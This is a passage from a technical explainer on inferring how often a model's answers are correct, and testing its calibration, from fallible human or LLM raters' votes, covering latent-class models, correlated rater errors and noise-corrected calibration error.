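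A round of EM never makes the observed verdicts less probable, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones without being the best, so the starting point matters. For instance, if every answer starts with the same probability, a_j and b_j are equal for every rater, so the verdicts appear uninformative and the probabilities never change. Starting from the share of votes avoids this and normally leads to the solution in which raters are better than chance. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) surveys newer methods based on the same averages as the hand calculation. These methods can also supply a good starting point for EM.

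Walter and Irwig give a real example in which three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. According to the fitted model, 5.4% of the men had it, and the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of cases. Taking the majority opinion as the truth gives lower miss rates of 15%, 25% and 16%, because a man whose thickening two readers missed then counts as healthy. But the model's miss rates are uncertain, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because there were so few cases. Walter and Irwig add that the second reader may look worse than the others only because the first and third tended to make the same mistakes.

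### The conditions for identification

The three-rater calculation relies on several assumptions, and each can fail.

| Condition | What happens without it |
| --- | --- |
| Errors are conditionally independent | The model mistakes shared errors for evidence of the truth (see "What if raters share the same mistakes?") |
| At least three raters are informative (a differs from b) | There are too few equations, as with two raters |
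| At least one rater is known to be better than chance | "Correct" and "incorrect" can be swapped |
| Each rater's a and b are the same for every answer | The two classes may be something other than correct and incorrect |
| Some answers are correct and some incorrect | All covariances are zero, exactly as if the raters were guessing |

To illustrate the fourth condition, suppose that all 10,000 answers are correct, but 6,000 are easy to follow and 4,000 are not. Raters accept 90% of the first kind and 20% of the second. The verdicts would have the same frequencies as before, so the model would again estimate that 60% of the answers are correct. The model finds two kinds of answers that raters treat differently, but the developer has to assume that these are the correct and incorrect ones.

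With three raters, fitting the model uses all the independent pattern frequencies, leaving none to check its assumptions. A fourth rater leaves six, so a developer can test whether the fitted model predicts how often each pattern of judgments occurs. Walter and Irwig warn that this test may have little power to detect a violated assumption, and that a bad fit doesn't show which assumption has failed.

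### More than two kinds of answer

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, treat the general problem, with any number of hidden classes and of labels that raters can choose. They build on a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s about three-way tables of numbers. For each rater, write down a table with one row for each true class, showing how often the rater gives each label to items of that class. The rater's *Kruskal rank* is the largest number k such that, in any k rows, none is a weighted combination of the others. If r is the number of classes and the ranks of three raters satisfy

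I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

the joint frequencies of their labels determine every table and the size of every class, except for the names of the classes.

With two classes, a rater has rank 2 if a and b differ and rank 1 if they are equal. Three informative raters have ranks that add up to 6, which is just enough, and replacing one of them with a guesser lowers the total to 5. With three classes and three labels, the theorem requires a total of 8, and three raters who can tell all the classes apart reach 9. Each rater has to distinguish more than in the two-class case, because a rater who treats two of the three classes alike has rank 1, which leaves a total of at most 7, too low for the theorem's guarantee.

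Allman and colleagues also show that when there are enough raters, the condition holds *generically*. The values for which it fails, such as a rater whose a exactly equals b, are a vanishingly small part of all possible values, like a line on a sheet of paper. This explained how researchers could use such models for decades, for example to identify bacteria, even though theorists had shown that some parameter values can't be recovered. Real values almost never fall exactly on the line, but a developer will need a lot of data if they lie close to it.

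Answers may fall into more than two hidden classes even when raters can only accept or reject them. For example, some wrong answers may be obvious enough that raters nearly always catch them, while others are subtle and often missed. With two-valued verdicts, the general result guarantees identification from five raters for three or four classes, and from seven raters for five to eight. Four raters are not always enough for three classes, even though they provide 15 frequencies for 14 unknowns. Allman and colleagues cite an example by the statistician Leo Goodman in which changing the unknowns can move the frequencies in only 13 independent directions, so infinitely many solutions fit. Even when three classes can be identified, someone still has to decide which of them count as correct.

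Nguyen and colleagues derive a stricter requirement of 2C − 1 labels per item for C classes, because they treat the labels as interchangeable and don't assume that each rater can tell all the classes apart. For two classes this is again three, but for 1,000 classes it is 1,999. Collecting that many is impractical, so they generate extra labels from those of similar items. This works if similar items have the same true label and raters make different mistakes on them. But a feature that misleads raters on one item will probably mislead them on similar items too.

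### From votes to a probability

Once a developer has estimates of μ, a_j and b_j, Bayes' rule converts any pattern of votes into a probability that the answer is correct. Before anyone votes, the odds in the worked example are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. An acceptance by a usual rater multiplies them by b/a = 4.5, and a rejection by (1 − b)/(1 − a) = 0.125. For two acceptances and one rejection the odds are

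1.5 × 4.5 × 4.5 × 0.125 = 3.8,

which is a probability of 79%. The probability is 99.3% if all three accept, 9.5% if one does and 0.3% if none does.

When the raters differ, it also matters who voted which way, which a vote count doesn't record. In the X-ray study, if only the first or only the third radiologist saw thickening, the fitted rates imply a 27% chance that it was present. If only the second did, the chance is 6%, because the second radiologist raised more false alarms and missed more cases than the others.

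Weighting raters in this way usually improves on a majority vote. Ibrahim and colleagues report results for three datasets labeled by crowd workers, with reference labels to check against. The Dawid-Skene model lowered the error rate from 34.9% to 30.0% on judgments of whether documents are relevant to a query, and from 10.3% to 7.3% on judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. On the 108 photographs of blue birds that Cheng and colleagues also used, it cut mistakes from 23 to 13. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a result that if the model holds and the error rates are known, mistakes become exponentially rarer as raters are added. The 13 mistakes that remained after 39 labels per photograph therefore suggest that the workers' errors were not independent.

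Even if every assumption holds, knowing the error rates doesn't tell the developer whether a particular answer is correct. More answers make the estimates of a, b and μ as precise as anyone likes, but an answer with two acceptances and one rejection still has a 79% chance of being correct. Choosing the more probable verdict for each of the 10,000 answers in the table gets 584 wrong (32 + 384 + 162 + 6), or 5.8%, and the percentage would be the same for a million answers with three votes each. To reduce it, the developer needs more votes per answer or better raters.

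Calibration concerns groups of answers and not single ones, so accurate error rates can be enough for it.

### Training confidence on the fitted probabilities

If the fitted model's assumptions hold, its probabilities are calibrated to truth. Of the answers with exactly two acceptances, 79% are correct. However, a language model trained to predict these probabilities will not, in general, be calibrated to truth.

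The reason is that the language model doesn't see the votes when it states its confidence. It learns the average of the fitted probabilities over all the votes that an answer might get. With three usual raters, that average is 0.919 for correct answers and 0.122 for incorrect ones, so for an answer with chance p of being correct, the best report in training is

0.122 + 0.797p.

An answer with a 90% chance of being correct would get a confidence of 0.84. This is hardly better than the 0.83 from training on a single rater's verdicts, and worse than the 0.89 from a majority vote. The error arises because the calculation gives every answer the same 60% chance of being correct before counting the votes, and three votes are too few to overcome that when the model's own information implies a 90% chance.

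The remedy is to start from the language model's confidence in the particular answer instead of from μ. For an answer with a 90% chance of being correct, the starting odds are 9 to 1, and two acceptances and one rejection raise the probability to 96% instead of 79%. The new probabilities average exactly 90% over the votes that such an answer can get. Training then alternates as in EM. The current confidence and the votes give a target for each answer, the model learns to predict the targets, and the error rates are estimated again. On average, training does not change a model that already reports the true p for every answer, because the average target for each answer equals the reported p. Ibrahim and colleagues describe several such *end-to-end* methods, which learn from the votes and the content of the items together, and find that they often do better than settling the labels first and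 then training on them.

A simpler method is to estimate a and b from the votes and use the corrected labels from the previous section, averaged over the raters. These labels are right on average for every answer, so the method needs no starting odds. Hanada and Futami used them to recalibrate the confidence of existing classifiers on four datasets, including one for predicting who will default on a credit card. Two to four simulated raters labeled each example, and the method estimated their error rates. The table shows the average ECE against the true labels after a recalibration method that sorts predictions into bins and replaces each prediction with the average label in its bin.

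| Dataset | Unadjusted | Adjusted to average votes | Adjusted to corrected labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 6.6% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| Credit default | 8.4% | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| Mortgage applications | 6.4% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Medical expenditure | 10.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |

Adjusting to the raw votes made calibration worse on three of the four datasets, while adjusting to the corrected labels removed most of the error. The raters were simulated to satisfy the model's assumptions, so these results show what the method can do under good conditions. Hanada and Futami also tried it on photographs that three people had each sorted into everyday categories, which were then merged into animals and vehicles. With these human raters, nothing guarantees that errors are independent or that error rates are constant. Adjusting to the votes lowered the ECE measured against those votes from 2.8% to 0.5%,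 but raised it against the dataset's reference labels. Adjusting to the corrected labels raised the ECE against the votes and lowered it against the reference labels. However, telling an animal from a vehicle is easy, and people who judge a model's answers to hard questions are more likely to be misled by the same things.

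## What if raters share the same mistakes?

In the previous section, three raters' votes were enough to show that 60% of a model's answers were correct. That calculation assumed that the raters made errors independently, given whether an answer was correct. Without that assumption, the same votes could occur even if fewer answers were correct.

In World 1, 60% of the answers are correct. Raters accept a correct answer with probability 0.9 and an incorrect one with probability 0.2, and they err independently.

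In World 2, only 50% of the answers are correct, and raters again accept each with probability 0.9. Another 10% are wrong but plausible, such as a proof with a subtle gap or a date that many people misremember, and raters accept these with probability 0.9 too. The remaining 40% are obviously wrong, and raters accept them with probability 0.2.

Suppose R raters judge an answer, and consider any pattern in which k particular raters accept it and the others reject it. In World 1, the probability of the pattern is

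0.6 · 0.9^k · 0.1^(R−k) + 0.4 · 0.2^k · 0.8^(R−k).

In World 2, it is

0.5 · 0.9^k · 0.1^(R−k) + 0.1 · 0.9^k · 0.1^(R−k) + 0.4 · 0.2^k · 0.8^(R−k).

Since 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, the two expressions are equal for every pattern and any number of raters. A developer with a thousand votes on each of a million answers still couldn't tell which world the votes came from. The expected results for three raters and 10,000 answers are as follows.

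| Raters who accept | Answers | Correct in World 1 | Correct in World 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4,406 | 4,374 (99.3%) | 3,645 (82.7%) |
| 2 | 1,842 | 1,458 (79.2%) | 1,215 (66.0%) |
| 1 | 1,698 | 162 (9.5%) | 135 (8.0%) |
| 0 | 2,054 | 6 (0.3%) | 5 (0.2%) |

In World 1, enough acceptances make it practically certain that an answer is correct. In World 2, the chance never rises above 5/6, or 83%, because one in six of the answers that look correct is wrong.

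The raters in World 2 share errors, even though they don't confer or copy each other, because some wrong answers are more convincing than others. A rater accepts 34% of all wrong answers but 57% of those that another rater has accepted, because those are more likely to be plausible. Answer-dependent errors therefore become shared errors when several people judge the same answers.

Fitting the Dawid-Skene model to these votes divides the answers into those raters usually accept and those they usually reject. In World 2, the first group contains both the correct answers and the plausible errors. The developer would estimate a at 0.2, when it is really 0.34. Labels corrected with that estimate would average 1 for plausible errors as well as for correct answers. A language model that could spot the obvious errors but not the plausible ones would learn to give 100% confidence to 6,000 answers,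 of which 5,000 are right.

Knowing the true average error rates wouldn't solve this. With a = 0.34 and b = 0.9, the correction formula turns an acceptance probability of 0.9 into 1 and one of 0.2 into −0.25. These values average 0.50 over all 10,000 answers, which matches the true accuracy, but the formula still gives the 6,000 answers that look correct a 100% chance of being correct.

### Dependent medical tests

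Medical statisticians have long known about this problem. If several tests look for the same substance in a blood sample, they will all tend to miss a patient who has very little of it. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, examine three hearing tests given to 666 subjects whose true hearing status was also known. A latent-class model with independent errors put the share with impaired hearing at 54%, when it was 42%. It also made the tests look much better than they were:

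| Hearing test | False positives, estimated | False positives, actual | Missed cases, estimated | Missed cases, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

For the first test, the gap b − a is 0.26, but the model's estimate is 0.71. The model assumes that tests agree only because they all respond to the patient's condition, so any other source of agreement makes them seem more accurate than they are. With only three tests, you can't detect the mistake from the results. According to the model, anyone with at least two positive results has at least a 78% chance of impaired hearing. But a doctor who diagnosed everyone with at least two positive results would wrongly diagnose 42% of the people without the impairment and miss 30% of those with it.

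Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, explains why the estimates err on the optimistic side, building on a 1988 result by Uebersax. Suppose that the votes depend on the truth only through the class that the model finds, as they do in World 2. One fifth of the wrong answers there look correct, so the true acceptance rate for wrong answers is a weighted average of the rates for the two classes:

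a = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34.

An average of 0.2 and 0.9 can't be lower than 0.2, so the estimated a is never too high. By the same argument, the estimated b is never too low.

Statisticians have proposed several alternatives to assuming independence. In the *random-effects* model, a hidden trait, such as the severity of the disease, shifts each patient's chances of a positive result on every test. The trait follows a bell curve across patients. In the *finite mixture* model, some patients are such clear cases that every test classifies them correctly, and errors on the rest are independent.

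Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, show that assuming the wrong form of dependence between tests can bias the estimates of the error rates and of the share of people with the disease. With only a few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which one is wrong. The same problem arises with human judges. For example, R Documentation's *dentistry* page, which lists Albert and Dodd's paper as a reference, describes a dataset of dentists' X-ray readings with only five votes for each tooth.

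*Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard* (Erosheva and Joutard) gives an example with six tests for chlamydia in 4,583 women. A model that assumes the tests' errors are independent fits badly, with a misfit score of 605, where lower is better. The random-effects and finite mixture models score 48.6 and 48.7, but one of the tests misses 25% of infections under the first model and 14% under the second. Another measure of fit favors the random-effects model, 42 to 76.

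But a better fit does not reliably identify the correct model. Erosheva and Joutard also generated data from the random-effects model, with tests that detect 90% of cases. With 1,000 simulated patients, the finite mixture model fitted very slightly better than the model that produced the data. With 4,000, the correct model fitted barely better, but its estimate of the detection rate was 94%, further from the true 90% than the finite mixture model's 88%. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review focused on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that the two forms of dependence are typically very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer.

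Albert and Dodd therefore advise researchers to report the range of estimates from several models. That is more honest than picking one, but the range covers only the models the researchers try. If the raters in World 2 were doctors, a researcher who tried the independence model would find a perfect fit and might see no reason to try another. The published version of Pepe and Janes's paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), concludes that assumptions about dependence have to rest partly on biological knowledge of how the tests produce their results. For raters, those assumptions would have to rest partly on knowledge of what misleads them.

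### What the votes show without independence

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, ask what a developer can learn if raters may share errors in any way at all. Their raters are language models, but the argument applies equally to people. Let P(v) be the observed frequency of a vote pattern v, and suppose that correct and incorrect answers both produce each pattern with probability P(v). Then, for any share μ of correct answers,

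μ · P(v) + (1 − μ) · P(v) = P(v).

Any value of μ from 0 to 1 fits the votes perfectly. In that case, raters may agree closely about something unrelated to correctness, such as writing style.

Assuming that correct answers get at least as many acceptances as incorrect ones doesn't help, because the two could still get equally many. Collecting more votes doesn't help either. Chen and colleagues prove that a method's 95% confidence intervals must cover, on average, at least 95% of the range from 0 to 1 to be valid under every form of dependence.

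What does help is a limit on how often raters are wrong. Suppose a developer can establish that raters accept at least a share s of the correct answers and reject at least a share t of the incorrect ones. In medical terms, s is a floor on sensitivity and t a floor on specificity. (A later section, "What further evidence can tie confidence to the truth?", covers how to obtain such floors.) Let q be the share of all answers that raters accept. Accepted correct answers alone make up at least sμ of the total, so q ≥ sμ. At most, raters accept every correct answer and a share 1 − t of the incorrect ones, so q ≤ μ + (1 − t)(1 − μ). Solving both for μ gives

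(q + t − 1)/t ≤ μ ≤ q/s,

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. These are the same limits that an earlier section applied to the chance that a single answer is correct, but here the floors need to hold only on average.

In both worlds, raters accept 62% of the answers. If we assume they accept at least 90% of correct answers and reject at least 80% of wrong ones, the share of correct answers lies between 0.42/0.8 = 52.5% and 0.62/0.9 = 68.9%. This range contains World 1's 60% but misses World 2's 50%, because raters in World 2 reject only 66% of wrong answers, not the assumed 80%. Lowering that minimum to 66% widens the range to between 42.4% and 68.9%, which contains both shares.

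Without further assumptions, no method can narrow these ranges from the average acceptance rate alone. Chen and colleagues show how to narrow them using the full distribution of votes when each answer has several. With three raters, for example, 62.5% of the answers get at least two acceptances. If many more than 62.5% were correct, some correct answers would have at most one acceptance, and raters could not be accepting 90% of correct answers on average. For the 10,000 answers, this reasoning narrows the first range to between 58.5% and 62.7%, and the second to between 42.4% and 62.7%.

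The narrower range is more useful if the floors are true, but false floors make it more misleading. A developer in World 2 who wrongly assumed a floor of 0.8 would be sure that at least 58.5% of the answers were correct. Developers can detect some false floors because no value of μ fits them, but they couldn't detect this one, because the votes are exactly the same as in World 1, where the floor is true.

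To say anything about calibration, the developer needs limits on the raters' error rates at each level of confidence, not just for all the answers together, and these are much harder to get. Suppose the language model gives its highest confidence to the 6,000 answers in World 2 that look correct, of which 83.3% are right. Raters accept 90% of them. Using the overall floor of 0.66 on the share of wrong answers that raters reject would put the share correct at 84.8% or more, which is too high. Because the wrong answers in this group are all plausible, raters reject only 10% of them, and lowering the floor to 0.1 widens the range to 0 to 100%. Average error rates measured on a random sample of answers therefore don't show how often raters are wrong about the answers in which the model is most confident.

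A developer may instead be able to defend a claim about one pattern of votes. If at least 80% of the unanimously accepted answers are correct, which is true in both worlds, then at least 0.8 × 44.06% = 35.2% of all answers are correct. Recording how each rater voted also helps. Chen and colleagues used three language models to label texts for toxicity, and the range was roughly half as wide when they applied a separate floor to each model as when they used only the vote count.

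### How many independent votes is a panel worth?

World 2 would be a curiosity if raters rarely shared mistakes, so it matters how common shared mistakes are. The usual measure converts the correlation between raters' errors into an *effective number of votes*. Suppose k raters have an average pairwise error correlation of ρ. The average of their errors then varies as much as it would for

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

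independent raters. If ρ is zero, this is k, and if ρ is 1, it is a single vote.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven developers classify 1,000 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human judgments per pair. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the human majority. The average correlation between the errors of pairs of models was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

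The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had kept their individual error rates but erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. On the 319 pairs where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. The Dawid-Skene model was right on 70.7% of the pairs, slightly fewer than the simple majority.

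Ambiguous sentences explain part of this, since a judge can disagree with the human majority without being mistaken. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. Using models from different developers didn't help much, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

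Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining mistakes overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth 1.4 independent votes.

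Ignoring the correlation can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues drew many sets of 100 comparisons and tested each set twice for a significant difference, once treating every judge's vote as separate evidence and once treating each comparison as one observation. On one category of questions, 28% of the sets showed a significant difference only when the votes were treated as separate evidence. On mathematics questions, this happened in at most 2% of the sets.

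The effective number measures how much the average error varies, but not which answers the raters get wrong. Hossain and colleagues distinguish errors that most judges share from errors concentrated in a smaller group, and find that the second pattern can make the majority less reliable while lowering the measured correlation. A higher effective number also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Six leading models combined with five open ones had an effective number of 3.8, but their majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three models with an effective number of 1.4.

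The same calculation gives an error correlation of 0.02 in World 1 and 0.31 in World 2. The leading models' error correlations are therefore at least as large as the one that makes World 2 misleading, though the causes may differ. Without the true answers to compare the votes against, a developer couldn't tell whether the correlation was 0.02 or 0.31.

Asking one model repeatedly gives even less independent evidence. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments of whether a response agreed with a reference answer. Seven open models each judged every item ten times under three different prompts. On the subset with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A latent-class model that treated them as independent underestimated the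 total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value calculated from human labels.

### Do people share mistakes too?

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the ChaosNLI datasets, about twice as many as the nine models. This probably overstates how independent people are, because the majority of the 100 annotators defines the right answer. If 70 of them misread a sentence in the same way, their answer counts as correct and the 30 careful readers count as wrong, so the estimate misses the mistake that the 70 share.

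Studies that check people's answers against something other than the majority answer are more informative. Spencer describes a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a low or failing grade. A latent-class model estimated that the first question missed 2.1% of those with a D or an F. The registrar's records showed that it missed 26.2%. Presumably, many people who had forgotten a bad grade, or preferred not to mention it, gave the same false answer each time. Each person gave all three answers, so this is closest to asking a single model repeatedly.

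The same evidence can also mislead different people. Spencer discusses an analysis of 411 American trials for burglary and car theft in which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict. Researchers used Hui and Walter's two-group method to estimate that juries convicted 0.9% of innocent defendants and judges none, although the standard error for judges was 40 percentage points. The method assumes that judge and jury err independently, but they hear the same witnesses. If a convincing witness is lying, both may convict, and the method will count their agreement as evidence of guilt. The group it classes as guilty may therefore be closer to the defendants who looked guilty at trial than to those who committed the crime.

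Crowd workers who judge separately also seem to share mistakes, as the bird photographs in the previous section suggested. These tasks all differ from judging a chatbot's answer to a hard question, so developers can't assume that raters' mistakes would be correlated to the same degree there. But raters who check such an answer often read the same explanation, search the same web pages and lack the same specialist knowledge, so there is little reason to expect them to make independent mistakes.

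### Models that estimate the dependence

Because raters' errors are so often not independent, researchers have built models that estimate the dependence along with the error rates. Each model requires some other assumption in place of independence.

| Model | What replaces independence |
| --- | --- |
| Random effects | A bell-shaped hidden trait of each answer shifts every rater's chance of accepting it |
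| Finite mixture | Some answers are so clear that every rater judges them correctly |
| Beta-binomial | Chances of acceptance follow a beta curve, with the same correlation for right and wrong answers |
| Ising, shared couplings | Raters' votes are linked in pairs, equally strongly for right and wrong answers |
| Ising, separate couplings | Raters' votes are linked in pairs, and the links may differ for right and wrong answers |

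Zhang and Martinez propose the beta-binomial model for repeated judgments by one language model. Each answer has its own chance of being accepted, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The average chance is b for correct answers and a for incorrect ones, and one additional number sets how much the chances vary around those averages. Estimating this number takes more votes per answer: five determine all the unknowns except in special cases, but four are not always enough. On the balanced part of their data, the model's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy and rate of wrongful acceptance about 90% of the time. This is a large improvement on the independence model and suggests that the beta distribution was roughly the right shape for this task.

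*Ising models*, which physicists developed to describe magnets, represent dependence as links between pairs of raters. A positive link makes it more likely that both accept. In the version studied by Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, the log-odds that an answer is correct are

constant + Σ c_j v_j + Σ d_jk v_j v_k,

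where v_j is 1 if rater j accepts and 0 if not, and the second sum runs over pairs of raters. The number d_jk is the difference between a pair's link on correct answers and its link on incorrect ones. If the links are the same for both, the second sum disappears and the result is a weighted vote, with the weights adjusted for raters who tend to repeat each other. If they differ, agreement between two raters can itself be evidence for or against an answer.

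An extreme example from Balasubramanian and colleagues shows how much evidence the pattern of agreement among judges can provide. Every judge accepts half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones, so a single vote carries no information about correctness. But the judges mostly vote together on correct answers, whether to accept or to reject, and their votes scatter on incorrect ones. The votes are useless to a method that assumes independence, however many judges there are. A rule based only on how lopsided the vote is makes fewer and fewer mistakes as judges are added. In a second example, every judge is better than chance, but a voting method that assumes independence still gets a fixed share of answers wrong, no matter how many judges vote.

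These results assume that we already know how the judges behave on correct and incorrect answers. Learning this from votes alone requires many raters, because the number of links grows quickly. With shared links, four raters provide 15 frequencies for 15 unknowns, and with separate links, five raters provide 31 for 31. Smaller panels can't determine all the unknowns. Even with enough raters, the links connect only pairs, and an error that misleads a whole panel may not be made up of pairwise links. Still, Balasubramanian and colleagues got better results than the classical methods on three real tasks (judging relevance, toxicity and summaries), with six language models as judges.

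All five models in the table fail on World 2 for the same reason. Each reduces to independent errors when its hidden trait, perfectly clear answers, extra variation or links are removed, so each can fit World 2's votes perfectly with the parameters of World 1. With five or more votes per answer, the beta-binomial model can fit them perfectly only this way. In World 2, wrong answers have a chance of acceptance of either 0.2 or 0.9, a distribution that doesn't follow a beta curve. Votes on wrong answers have a correlation of 0.35, while votes on correct answers have none. A developer who fitted the beta-binomial model to check for shared errors would get an accuracy of 60% and a correlation of zero.

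Some cases with known answers would reveal the difference, because they would show raters accepting 34% of the wrong answers instead of 20%. *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (Albert and Dodd, 2008) finds that choosing between models of dependence between raters is easier when some patients also get the definitive test. According to a summary by the National Institutes of Health, if even a small percentage of cases are verified, the estimated error rates hardly depend on which model the researcher chooses.

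## How can calibration to truth be tested with fallible labels?

If fallible raters decide which answers count as correct, the usual test of calibration measures calibration to their judgments. Suppose that 90% of the answers in a bin are correct, and that a rater accepts 20% of incorrect answers (a = 0.2) and 90% of correct ones (b = 0.9). The rater then accepts 83% of the answers in the bin. A model that gives these answers a confidence of 0.83 passes the test, while a model that gives them 0.90, the true share, looks overconfident by 7 points.

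More generally, suppose that a share m of the answers given confidence c is correct. The gap that the test measures is

0.2 + 0.7m − c = 0.7(m − c) + (0.2 − 0.3c).

The term 0.7(m − c) is the real calibration gap, shrunk by 30%. The rest remains even if the model is perfectly calibrated, and it makes confidence look 20 points too low at the bottom of the scale and 10 points too high at the top.

This can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. The table shows three ways of assigning confidence to the 1,000 answers from the first section, which fall into groups of 200, 300 and 500.

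| Confidence in the three groups | ECE against the truth | ECE against the verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 (the original model) | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.50, 0.60, 0.84 (the shares correct) | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 0.55, 0.62, 0.79 (the shares accepted) | 0.04 | 0.00 |

A developer who picks the model with the lowest measured ECE will choose one that predicts the rater's judgments over one that is calibrated to truth. A larger test set would only make the developer more certain to pick the wrong model.

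### Noise-corrected calibration error

Hanada and Futami propose a *noise-corrected ECE*, which estimates calibration to truth from fallible judgments alone. It has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's a and b, for example from how often several raters agree.
2. Replace every verdict A with the corrected label (A − a)/(b − a), which is right on average, and average these labels over the raters of each answer.
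3. Sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the corrected labels in each bin.
4. Take the absolute difference between that average and the bin's average confidence, and weight it by the bin's share of the answers.

In the group of 500 answers with confidence 0.90, the usual rater accepts 394 and rejects 106 on average. The average corrected label is (394 × 1.143 − 106 × 0.286)/500 = 0.84, so the gap is 0.06, the same as with true labels. The other two groups have gaps of 0 and 0.10, and the ECE across all three groups is 0.06, which is its true value.

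Hanada and Futami weight the raters by how precise their corrected labels are. If the usual rater works alongside a weak one with a = 0.5 and b = 0.7, and 70% of the answers are correct, the weak rater's corrected labels vary about 25 times as much around the truth as the usual rater's. The best weights are then 96% for the usual rater and 4% for the weak one.

In step 1, agreement between raters reveals a and b only if the raters err independently. The later steps don't need independence, so if the developer knows the rates from another source, the corrected averages are right even for raters who copy each other. The later steps do require each rater's a and b to be the same at every level of confidence.

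### Three sources of error

Hanada and Futami prove a limit on how far the estimate can be from the true ECE. It is the sum of three terms.

*Binning* matters because opposite errors inside a bin cancel. Narrower bins reduce this problem, provided that the calibration gap changes smoothly with confidence.

*Sampling* error comes from the finite number of test answers. For one rater with known error rates, M bins and n answers, this term is at most

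1/(b − a) × √(2(M log 2 + log 40)/n)

with 95% probability. With the usual rater, ten bins and 10,000 answers, it is 0.066. With a rater whose gap b − a is only 0.1, it is 0.46, which makes the guarantee worthless. Typical errors are much smaller than these worst-case limits.

*Errors in the estimated rates* contribute at most the larger of the errors in the estimates of a and b, divided by the estimated gap. A developer who takes b to be 0.95 when it is 0.90 could be off by 0.05/0.75, or nearly 7 percentage points. Collecting more test answers doesn't reduce this term. The developer also can't calculate it without knowing the true a and b, so the limit doesn't give a margin of error for a particular test.

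Narrower bins reduce binning error but contain fewer answers, which increases sampling error. If the number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of answers, halving the combined error takes about eight times as many answers. The error shrinks at the same rate with true labels, but it starts out larger with the usual rater's verdicts.

ECE is also biased upward in small samples, because it averages absolute gaps, so random errors in either direction increase it. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 1,000 answers spread evenly over ten bins, its measured ECE would be about 3% with true labels and about 5% with the usual rater's corrected labels.

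Hanada and Futami's simulations show the same bias. They used 8,000 examples and three raters with error rates between 6% and 18%. For a perfectly calibrated predictor, the estimated ECE averaged 1.3% instead of zero. For two predictors with true ECEs of 9.0% and 8.3%, the estimates were off by only about 0.4 points on average.

In another simulation, three nearly calibrated versions of a predictor had average ECEs of 0.6%, 1.0% and 1.6%. The corrected estimates, each from 4,000 test examples, averaged 2.28%, 2.25% and 2.21%, which reverses their order. At this sample size, the corrected test can detect a large calibration error but can't show which of two nearly calibrated models is better calibrated.

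### Recalibrating with corrected labels

A developer can use corrected labels both to test a model's confidence and to adjust it. As described earlier, the adjustment worked well with *histogram recalibration*, which replaces each prediction with the average label in its bin.

Hanada and Futami also tried two less flexible methods, temperature scaling and *Platt scaling*, which multiplies a prediction's log-odds by one constant and adds another. The table shows the average ECE against the true labels in experiments with simulated raters.

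| Dataset | Unadjusted | Temperature, raw | Temperature, corrected | Platt, raw | Platt, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 6.6% | 12.2% | 3.0% | 12.3% | 2.4% |
| Credit default | 8.4% | 12.5% | 5.5% | 10.1% | 2.4% |
| Mortgage applications | 6.4% | 15.3% | 4.4% | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| Medical expenditure | 10.7% | 19.1% | 12.1% | 11.8% | 3.4% |

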